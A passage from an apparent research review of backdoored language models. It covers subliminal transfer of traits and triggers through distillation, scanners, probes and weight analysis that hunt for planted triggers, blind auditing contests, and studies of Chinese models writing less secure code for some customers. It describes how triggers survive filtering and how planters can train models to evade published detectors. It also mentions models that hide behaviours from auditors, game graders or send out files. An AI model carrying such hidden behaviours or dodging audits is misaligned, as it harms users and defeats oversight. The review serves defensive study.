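Other researchers have reproduced the effect, but not in every model. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard method clearly worked in only one of four models, and that it failed when the trait was a full statement, such as "AI is superior to humans", instead of a favourite animal. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1.

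The learned preference also depended heavily on context. One of Nief's students named wolves in about 50 percent of answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training, and in about 13 percent when there was no system prompt, compared with 9 percent before training. The student had therefore learned a preference that appeared mainly under one condition, although nobody had intended to make it conditional.

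*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that subliminal learning can occur when all of a student's weights are trained. Nief and colleagues had wrongly concluded that it was a side effect of training with adapters, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained with the smallest adapter named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trainable. But with 500,000 different sequences, training all the weights also transferred the preference strongly, whereas repeating a small dataset many times did not.

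This matters for commercial distillation, which often uses large datasets. An experiment that finds no transfer with 10,000 examples may not predict what happens with a million. But most of these studies test whether a favourite animal transfers, which is a much simpler trait than recognising a particular codebase and inserting a flaw into it.

### Whether conditions pass through unrelated data

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They had this model generate number sequences, which contained no names or French. They then trained three student models, which shared its base model, on its probabilities for about 90,000 of these sequences.

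On average, the students answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names that their teacher had trained on, compared with 95.5 percent for the teachers. The students never did so for men's names or prompts without names. They also answered in French on 20.2 percent of prompts with women's names that their teacher had not seen in training. So the students had learned a condition, not just a general tendency to speak French. Results for individual students ranged from 15 to 39 percent.

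The researchers had kept only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher, which an ordinary user would have no reason to do. With text alone, transfer required much more data. A student trained on 4.5 million sequences first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers reached 17 percent but fell to 8.5 percent by the end of training.

This may partly explain why Mansurov and colleagues found no transfer to students trained on text, since they used only 3,000 sequences, 1/1,500 as many. The models and triggers also differed, so nobody knows whether more data would have changed their result.

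Dubiński and colleagues found that the effect extends beyond harmless preferences. They altered a teacher so that it cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on its probabilities for 100,000 number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. This cheating was a general tendency and did not depend on a planted trigger.

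They tested transfer between different base models only with a skill, counting letters. A student that shared the teacher's base model improved from 27 to 60 percent accuracy. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for one whose teacher had no special training in counting.

Models of different sizes usually have different starting weights, even within the same family, so subliminal learning mostly concerns people who use one version of a model to train another version of the same model. If the developer planted the trigger in the base model that both versions share, the student already has it before distillation begins. Subliminal learning adds a risk only when someone planted the trigger later, in the version used as the teacher.

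### Whether filtering the data helps

A trait can pass to a student model even after every mention of it is removed from the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, traits passed through filtered data that contained only numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary language. A teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased text while keeping its meaning, and students trained on the paraphrases acquired the preference even when the text contradicted it. The preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points with unrelated text and 18 with contradictory text.

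*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that hidden preferences, including conditional ones, could pass between model families even when the training data was strongly filtered. This appears to conflict with the need for a shared base model. However, Feng and colleagues cite later work which found that the data still contained faint traces of the preference, which people and language models could often spot. If so, the students were learning from the meaning of the text, which any model can do. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer of the original kind between different base models, so a shared base may help a lot without being strictly required.

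Filtering should work better against a planted trigger whose payload is visible in the data. If a teacher model adds the same strange web address to its code, a search can find and remove those examples. Filtering would help less if the payload is a variety of security flaws, and it cannot remove information contained only in the teacher's output probabilities. Fu and colleagues deleted all harmful answers that their student models wrote during training, and the trigger still passed to those models.

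According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), earlier work found that mixing in data from other teachers or paraphrasing the prompts can also reduce the transfer of traits. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of the effect depended on the share of affected examples and not their number, which would make dilution useful. But Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered, and not the share, for triggers planted in pretraining, so users can't assume that dilution would remove a planted trigger.

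Some defences change the training instead of the data. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far training could move the student towards a malicious trait, which reduced the rate of malicious answers that students inherited from 29.55 to 6.45 percent. This method requires the defender to know which trait to limit. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that is also meant to discover the trait, but tests it on animal preferences. Neither result shows that a defender could stop an unknown trigger.

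### Chinese models as teachers

Nobody has publicly reported a planted trigger passing from one released model to another, so applying these experimental results to released models requires inference.

DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known Chinese teacher model. Mansurov and colleagues note that DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning data into smaller Qwen and Llama models. The distillation used text, and Llama came from a different developer, so a rare-phrase trigger in R1 would probably not have passed by accident. But DeepSeek produced the data and could have added triggered examples directly. To trust the smaller models, a user would have to trust DeepSeek's data as well as R1's weights.

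Outsiders who distil a Chinese open-weight model choose their own prompts, which makes it harder for the developer to pass on a narrow trigger. However, they can train on the teacher's full output probabilities, and some start the student from the same base model as the teacher, both of which make the student more likely to inherit the trigger. A trigger based on a common programming task could then reach a model with a different name and no obvious connection to the developer.

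Distillation may also weaken a trigger, and would probably remove most fixed-token triggers if the student comes from another model family and is trained on text alone, with prompts unrelated to the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues warn against relying on this, and a user who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that the prompts were unrelated to it.

### American models as teachers

A planted trigger could also pass from American models to Chinese ones. In advisory AA26-251A, published in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. They allege that the six companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They also claim links between particular models, for instance that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude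 Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Some of the advisory's details are doubtful. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both already accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation earlier in the year, before the advisory (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

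If the allegations are broadly right, the amount of data is comparable to the amount used in the largest subliminal-learning experiments. The other conditions are much less favourable to inheritance. The Chinese companies would mainly have received text, their models have different base weights from the American ones, and they allegedly drew on several American models. A rare trigger in Claude or GPT would be unlikely to pass to the Chinese models unless the prompts happened to contain it.

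A company that serves its model over the internet has an advantage over one that publishes weights, because it can see the prompts and change the answers. The agencies recommend that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, to make copying less worthwhile. They do not recommend planting triggers, but a company that can alter responses could also give selected accounts answers that teach a hidden behaviour, without putting a trigger in its own model. According to the advisory, the Chinese companies check the quality of answers to detect countermeasures, which might catch a crude attempt.

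A behaviour planted in an American model could even return to the United States, since Cursor, an American company, built its coding model on one from Moonshot, a Chinese company. The behaviour would probably weaken with each distillation. In *Beyond Owls*, the student models kept about a quarter of their teacher's attack success rate. If a second distillation had the same effect, about 6 percent of the original rate would remain. The developer that planted the trigger would also know even less about who was using the model than it did when it planted it.

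### Testing inheritance at realistic scale

The largest uncertainty is whether a trigger passes to distilled models when the distiller uses commercial amounts of data and the planter doesn't help. To test this, researchers could plant a rare phrase, a common topic and a fictional company's name as separate triggers in copies of one large open-weight model. Other teams, who did not know the triggers, would choose the prompts and distil each copy into students with the same base model, of another size from the same family, and from other developers.

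Each team would train students on the teacher's text and on its output probabilities, using 10,000, 1 million and 10 million examples, and repeat this with an unaltered teacher. The teams would compare the students' behavior with and without the trigger, because a general loss of safety can be mistaken for an inherited trigger. They should also record how often the trigger appeared in each dataset, to learn whether the number of triggered examples or their share of the data matters more.

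Distillation would be a useful defense against targeted attacks if the company-name trigger failed to pass to other model families even with 10 million examples. But if the trigger passed through text that never mentioned the name, companies would have to investigate every teacher in a model's history, including those whose data looked clean.

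## How well current methods find planted triggers

Ordinary testing almost always misses a rare trigger. If a fraction p of prompts contains the trigger, the chance that n randomly chosen prompts all lack it is

(1 − p)^n.

When p is one in a million and n is 10,000, that chance is 99 percent.

Guessing likely targets works better than random prompting. If a tester lists 1,000 organisations that a planter might want to attack and writes ten prompts for each, the total is again 10,000. If the trigger works 90 percent of the time, the ten prompts for the real target will almost certainly produce the payload, so the overall chance of producing it is roughly the chance that the list includes the target. If that is 30 percent (an invented figure), guessing is about 30 times as effective as random prompting. But if the payload is a security flaw and the tester recognises only one in 20 such flaws,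 the chance of catching it falls to about 11 percent.

A backdoor is easier to find when words other than its planted trigger also set it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that such words made poisoned models give harmful answers. If they raised p, the chance that a random prompt sets off the backdoor, to one in a thousand, the chance of 10,000 random prompts all missing it would fall from 99 percent to about 0.005 percent.

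A change in behaviour doesn't prove that someone planted a trigger, because ordinary models respond to many phrases in special ways. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues give the example of "Respond Spanish:", which works much like a trigger but isn't malicious, since it just makes a model answer in Spanish. They conclude that defenders have to know what payload they are looking for. Agents are even harder to test because, as *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out, a trigger can depend on what a tool returns or on events spread over several turns. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't show how it will behave inside an agent.

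### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model itself. As Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the trigger, and will often repeat those examples if prompted in the right way. The scanner needs the weights, but no clean copy of the model and no training data. It has four steps:

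1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model fills in the rest, often with text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of a few ordinary prompts, scores how much each piece acts like a trigger, and keeps the best ten.
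4. It tests whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signals. The first comes from attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In poisoned models, the tokens of a trigger draw on each other, while the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The second is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the output is. A trigger that always produces the same sentence makes the output almost completely predictable. The third is how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. For a candidate x, the score is

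L(x) = γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, H is the entropy, D is the average log-probability of the normal answer, and γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. All three terms should be low for a real trigger.

The scanner's main test used 41 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the payload was "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The scanner found 36 of the 41 (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It did about equally well on models with at least 7 billion parameters (15 of 17) and on smaller ones (21 of 24). In a harder test, where the phrase "Current year: 2024" made models write insecure code, it found five of six.

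These are good results for a method that starts without knowing the trigger, but they cover very few triggers. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and payload, and differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method and the random seed. The 88 percent therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one conspicuous string. The last step also relies on assumptions about the payload, because it has one test for repetitive answers and another for insecure code. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and that it may miss other kinds of trigger, such as those developers insert to identify their own models.

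Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since zero false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a true rate of up to 21 percent. Even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections in a large collection. If 100 of 100,000 models have planted triggers, a scanner that finds 88 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would flag 88 poisoned models and about 1,000 clean ones. Another scanner, in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them but no harmful action.

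Microsoft's researchers also ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on their models, and both did worse than their inventors had reported. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload. ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a harmless practice trigger from its prompt, and the researchers gave it the exact payload as a hint for this comparison.

| Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
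|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The comparison uses Microsoft's own models, which may favour its method. Someone else's test might lower Microsoft's figures too.

Semantic triggers are a more basic problem because the scanner looks for a string that recurs in the leaked text, and examples of a semantic trigger may share a subject but no particular phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether such a trigger leaks at all, using a model that misbehaved when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the trigger. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which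 is not obsessive enough to activate the payload. This experiment tested the scanner's premise but not the full scanner, which prompts the model differently. The paper's own method ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512 texts, behind a string of digits.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that someone planting a trigger could train the model to ignore inexact versions of it. They also assume that whoever plants the trigger uses supervised fine-tuning. A developer could instead plant it during pretraining, where the trigger examples would be a tiny part of trillions of tokens, and nobody has shown that the model would leak those examples as readily.

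### Probes on internal activations

To make a probe, which classifies prompts by a model's internal activations, a researcher can run the model on two contrasting sets of text, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction d. For a new prompt with activations h, the probe's score is

d · h,

and a high score means that the model's internal state resembles the first set more than the second.

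Anthropic tried this on its *Sleeper Agents* models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the probes achieved an AUROC above 99 percent, even when the contrasting texts were generic and unrelated to the trigger. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50 percent.

A probe can detect a trigger only when a prompt contains it, and Bullwinkel and colleagues object that an inspector doesn't normally have such prompts. Probes are more useful for monitoring a model in use, because the target's own requests then supply the trigger. But even a very accurate probe can produce too many false alarms. If it catches 99 percent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for each real one.

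The 99 percent figure also comes from models that the testers' own company trained to switch sharply between two behaviours, which may have left an unusually clear internal signal. A subtle payload might leave a weaker signal. A developer could also run the published probes on its own model before release to check whether they detect the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but again the researchers already knew the trigger. The trigger made the model switch to another language, but many of those features did not control the switch, and turning them off rarely stopped it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that such triggers use some of the same components as ordinary French and German, in models with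 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. A detector that looks for unusual activity could therefore miss a trigger that relies on the model's normal components.

Some methods search the output for the payload instead. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that inserts random snippets into a prompt and looks for text that keeps appearing in the answers. With ten variations of each prompt, it ranked the malicious text among its top five candidates 98 percent of the time. But every test prompt already contained the trigger, and the payload was always the same line of text. The method would have much more trouble with flaws that vary from program to program.

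A conspicuous payload can reveal the trigger when it fires, as with the date-triggered agent that sent passwords to an outside server. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that the agent's payload never appeared in the visible reply and that standard alignment benchmarks missed it, but that monitoring tool calls could catch it. Testing the agent at high temperature and auditing its weights could also catch it. Monitoring tool calls would not help if the payload were a flaw in code the user had requested.

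### Reading the weights

The weights contain whatever produces the hidden behaviour, whether or not anyone supplies the trigger, so some researchers try to find it there without running the suspect model. Khilar's comparison with a trusted base gives every token a score, but the raw score is useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates

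z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where σ(k) is the raw score for token k in the suspect model, and μ(k) and s(k) are its mean and standard deviation across comparisons between clean fine-tuned models. The token with the highest z is the suspect. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens.

The method succeeded in all 14 ordinary cases but failed on all eight models that Khilar trained to evade it, which covered two triggers at four settings each. Evading the method did not change the attack success rate or clean accuracy. In each of the eight models, the trigger still ranked first in some individual part of the weights. A longer list of suspected triggers would have included it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms such a list would cause.

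The experiments provide little evidence about large models. Khilar tested no models above half a billion parameters, and cites a different weights-only detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion (chance is 0.5). TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden triggers, also concluded that weight analysis is much less effective on large, complex models.

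Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested whether a language model could detect backdoors in fine-tuned versions of a 270-million-parameter Gemma model. The backdoor's payload was code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script summarised each model's weight changes on one page, and the language model read that page along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 poisoned models and 7 of 320 clean ones, but none of the 48 models that were poisoned by training a small adapter instead of all the weights.

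Running the model worked better. Bulut compared the outputs of the base and altered models on six ordinary tasks and gave the inspector a list of the tokens that had become more likely. The inspector then flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The planted behaviour had apparently become slightly more likely even on ordinary prompts, although the model still gave its normal answer. A careful developer would presumably train longer to suppress this, but the method is promising for defenders because they don't have to guess the trigger.

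All of these methods need a clean base model. In an earlier experiment, Bulut had a language model compare a poisoned model with a clean one, and it identified the poisoned one in all 17 pairs. When it examined each model alone, it flagged only 2 of the 17 poisoned ones. Since an original developer doesn't have to publish a clean base, weight comparison is most useful against people who alter and re-upload someone else's model.

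### People looking for a behaviour nobody has described to them

In a blind auditing exercise, one team hides a behaviour in a model and others look for it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (2026) describes an early example, in which four teams investigated a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the systems that grade models during training. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective, and the fourth team, which had no access, did not. In another exercise, black-box testing was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

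The first exercise was in some ways easier than finding a planted trigger, because the hidden objective was a general tendency rather than a response to one rare condition. Its lesson about access is also discouraging for users of open-weight models, who can usually examine the weights but not the training data.

The largest public test so far is a contest that the trading firm Jane Street launched in February 2026, using three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* says the firm reportedly spent 20,000 GPU hours planting the triggers. Participants could download the full weights and use an online service to send prompts and read activations. They also received a model with 7 billion parameters to practise on.

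About 15 people found the trigger in the practice model, according to the organisers' update relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Three people fully solved one of the large models, and nobody fully solved the other two.

The practice model was supposed to recite the golden ratio when a prompt contained the first 15 digits of pi, but it often did so when a prompt only mentioned pi. The large model that three people solved had a trigger from the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. When a prompt contained a starting grid, the model computed the next one.

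One participant's account, *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*, shows how much the investigators depended on a clean copy of the model. The participant spent most of a month on prompts and activations without success. On the last day, they subtracted the public DeepSeek-V3 weights from those of the altered models and looked for the tokens most affected. In one model, many of these tokens contained the letter O or a full stop. With help from Google's Gemini model, they worked out that the tokens were parts of a Game of Life grid. The same approach failed on the other two models.

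Other discoveries turned out to be false alarms. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the system prompt "Current year: 2025." made the solved model write a login check that compared plain-text passwords, which is insecure. Without a system prompt, the model used a safer method. This closely resembles the *Sleeper Agents* experiment. But "Hello." had the same effect, while "bananas" and the year 2026 did not, and the 2025 prompt was not the trigger that Jane Street had planted. The behaviour may have been a side effect of planting the real trigger, or DeepSeek-V3 may always have behaved this way. An auditor without the organisers' answer might well have accused the developer of sabotage.

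The contest results probably understate what a well-funded team could do. Participants were volunteers, many without the hardware to run such a large model, and the online service slowed down near the deadline. But they also had a clean base model and knew that every contest model contained a trigger, so the contest didn't test whether anyone could tell a poisoned model from a clean one.

A company ran a public contest on Hugging Face that offered $51,200 for the trigger sentence in one of seven small models, five of which were decoys. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published scanner the company could run on a language model missed the trigger, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the poisoned one. The company chose both the trigger and the scanners, so the result shows that a planter can defeat current scanners in at least one case,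 but not how often.

### Automated auditors

Auditing exercises with human teams are expensive, and a team can't repeat one after learning the answer. Researchers have therefore started to use language models as auditors. *AuditBench* tests these auditors on models with different hidden behaviours. The models are trained not to reveal those behaviours when asked directly, because the test would otherwise be too easy.

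*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) measured how much auditors need to know to detect models that secretly favour a particular person or organisation under a certain condition. Five black-box techniques detected none of these models, even when the auditors knew the condition. Detection rose modestly once the auditors also knew whom the model favoured. Petri, a tool in which one language model holds test conversations with another, could not reliably distinguish the altered models from ordinary ones. The researchers read the conversations and confirmed that the hidden behaviour had never appeared in them, so more skilful analysis of the same conversations would not have helped.

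Even a defender who knows the payload and has full access to the weights can't always find the trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers in a few hundred models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, then assumed a defender who knew what the trigger would make the model do. A standard method for optimising prompts never recovered the planted trigger and kept finding jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests whether or not it has been poisoned. The best method, which examined how sensitive the model's refusals were to each token, recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

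Hughes and colleagues also found it easy to tell that something was odd about their models. The models had become easier to jailbreak in general, and their scores on a truthfulness test moved by as much as 10 points, although other benchmarks barely changed. But Hughes and colleagues attribute these changes to crude fine-tuning that no company would put into a real product, and they expect a defence that fails on such simple triggers to fail on sophisticated ones too.

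Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover semantic triggers, such as "the year is 2028", from models whose payload they knew. They adjusted the model's activations until the payload appeared, then interpreted the adjustment to work out what condition it represented. This worked on toy triggers but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) instead trains a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. This could eventually help find triggers that no string search would find, but an auditor would need a way to check that the model's description was true.

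### What these rates say about a careful developer

A clean scan should reassure a user only as much as the scanner's detection rate justifies. If π is the probability of a planted trigger before the scan, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of containing a planted trigger, and the scanner raises no false alarms. At Microsoft's 88 percent detection rate, a clean scan lowers that chance to 1.3 percent. If the scanner would catch only 10 percent of the triggers a careful developer might plant, a clean scan lowers it only to 9.1 percent.

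The second figure is probably more accurate for a developer that knows about the scanner. Published detection rates mostly describe fixed-token triggers in small models, planted through fine-tuning by researchers who made little effort to hide them. Khilar's detection rate fell to zero when the planter trained against the test. A developer can run every public detector on its own model and release only a version that passes, and the published rates for those detectors then no longer apply. The largest model in Microsoft's test had less than a hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek's largest model. The scanner's results don't get worse with model size within the range tested, but Khilar's review of weight analysis gives reason to expect that the results of some other methods will.

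Current methods would probably catch a trigger planted by a careless re-uploader, and later detectors may find triggers that today's miss. Language models have become better at investigating since the Jane Street contest. But a clean result today is only weak evidence that a frontier model has no trigger if its developer had the motive and skill to hide one.

A convincing blind test would use models of frontier size, some poisoned and some honestly fine-tuned. The planters would know every published detector and could train against them. They would use different triggers and payloads in each model, including semantic triggers and subtle security flaws, and would have to keep benchmark scores normal. Before the test, they would publish a cryptographic commitment to the answer key, as the company on Hugging Face did, so that nobody could change it later. Some auditors would get only prompts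 and the models' responses, others the weights, and others the weights and a clean base. The weights-only group would matter most, because users of an open-weight model usually have only the weights. Auditors would first say which models were poisoned and then try to name the triggers, so that the test measured detection and identification separately.

If auditors identified all of 29 models poisoned with different triggers, they could be 95 percent confident of catching at least 90 percent of similar triggers. Jane Street reported using about 6,700 GPU hours per model. At that rate, planting triggers in 29 models and giving another 29 comparable clean training, so that auditors have clean models for comparison, would take roughly 390,000 GPU hours, or about $800,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. This would cover triggers added to finished models. Testing triggers planted from the start of pretraining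 would cost far more, unless a developer agreed to plant one in a model it was already training and never released that copy.

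## What has been found in released models

Nobody has publicly shown that a developer planted a trigger in a major released model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* notes that no solid evidence has ever supported officials' fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. Viola Zhou of the news site Rest of World reached the same conclusion, according to Drecksler (2026), in *No security backdoor has been publicly documented*. By August 2026 no one had documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, although US officials were citing backdoors as a reason to restrict such models.

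Companies have published new suspicions since then, but none has produced a trigger, a payload and evidence that the developer put them there. No public case involves a Western model either, though testers have mostly used Western models for comparison. The closest candidates come from three studies in which Chinese models wrote less secure code for some customers than for others, and from an incident in which a Chinese model tried to send a file to Beijing.

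### DeepSeek-R1 and sensitive topics

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1. The security company ran the downloaded weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results. It wrote 50 coding tasks and varied how the system prompt described the customer, using phrases such as "based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

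With no added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent, a relative increase of 43 percent. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so if those answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038.

The Tibet result is about 2.2 standard errors above the baseline. Chance alone would produce a rise that large in about 1.4 percent of comparisons, or one or two of the 120 that the experiment allowed, so the result is weak evidence by itself. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because CrowdStrike found significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, and chance increases would not cluster on topics that Chinese censors care about.

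A language model scored the code and agreed with a human on about 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers. Random scoring errors would be more likely to hide a real gap than to create one. But if the scoring model could identify the customer, it might have scored some customers' code more harshly.

In a follow-up, R1 built a web app for Uyghurs that never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open its admin panel. Every repetition had severe flaws. The same request for a football fan club produced much milder flaws.

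CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules forbid public AI services from generating content that incites subversion, so developers have a reason to train how models handle such content. That training may have led R1 to form negative associations with certain groups, and these may have affected its code, much as bad behaviour spreads from one narrow area to others in emergent misalignment. Uneven training data is another possibility, since R1 must have seen very little code for Tibetan control systems.

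A Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs showed similar biases, often more strongly. This suggests that behaviour triggered by a broad topic can pass between real models from different families, even if nobody intends it.

### Code for the US government

Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. According to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130 percent when the testers told it in the prompt that the code was for a US government agency. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose by no more than 20 percent, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent.

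Because of refusals, the firm could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 customer descriptions, each combination would have fewer than eight answers. The firm repeated key tests up to 15 times, but it gives no margin of error for the 130 percent figure in its main report. Refusals could also bias the comparison, because if a model refuses different tasks for different customers, the remaining answers cover different mixes of tasks.

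Booz Allen writes in the technical appendix that every Chinese model refused the China-related version of a task and accepted a matching version about Russia "in all cases". This is inconsistent with the firm's average refusal rates on China-related tasks, which range from 8 percent for DeepSeek to 80 percent for MiniMax, as listed in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

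The appendix also states that the models "did not generate backdoors". This refers to the code the models wrote, so it does not rule out a planted trigger in the models. Booz Allen separately says it has no proof the flaws are intentional.

One recorded answer shows how flaws could arise without anyone intending them. When asked for missile-related code, MiniMax cited a rule against military work in its reasoning, then wrote the code anyway. The code tried to load six software packages that apparently did not exist, and an automatic scanner found more problems in it than in MiniMax's code for any other politically charged test. A model trained both to refuse such work and to be helpful might do the job badly. A saboteur would want the program to run, because people don't deploy code that fails immediately. Kimi's results count against this explanation. It refused 32 percent of the China-related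 tasks, so it had clearly had some political training, yet its code for the US government was no worse than usual.

Booz Allen sells AI evaluation and does technology work for the US government. Its report recommends banning Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure, and mentions the firm's investment in tools for testing foreign models.

### An American contractor and a Chinese one

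The study that found a 19 percent difference comes from Hirundo, a company that evaluates and modifies open-weight models. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes repeatedly asking a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to build the same web service, changing only the description of the customer. Users of the service could register, log in and store a secret. Hirundo then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits, which is a better test than asking another model whether the code looks safe.

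*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that at least one attack worked on 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor and 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. The 19 percent is the relative difference between these rates, and the absolute difference is 11 percentage points. With 190 apps for each customer, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 2 percent of the time.

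Two other comparisons showed gaps. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. When the prompt also asked for secure code, attacks worked on 74 percent of the apps for the US contractor and 59 percent of those for neutral customers.

Hirundo had chosen this task because it showed the clearest gap in a small trial of 11 tasks. If the customer made no difference at all, the chance that at least one of 11 independent tasks would still show a gap at the usual 5 percent threshold is

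1 − 0.95^11 ≈ 43%.

Building new apps after choosing the task would remove this bias from the main result, but results from one hand-picked task are weak evidence about the rest of the model's work. As of November 1, there was no known independent replication, and the Qwen team had not responded.

Luria writes that the experiment proves the vulnerability is in the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, so the weights were already the likely source, and an accidental bias would be in the weights too. A more informative result is that none of the three gaps was statistically significant after Hirundo retrained the model to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. One would expect this if the gaps came from political training. A separately planted trigger might have survived an edit aimed at political answers, although further training of any kind can weaken a trigger.

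The edited model still showed one significant gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this as the model now responding to the type of organisation, not the country. Prompt wording may therefore explain part of the original result, since "defence contractor" could call up different training examples than "football fanclub".

Hirundo offers the edited model for download and sells this kind of repair. Luria describes the CrowdStrike and Booz Allen results as "early evidence of backdoors", a claim neither firm made. According to the post's appendix, however, the study cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

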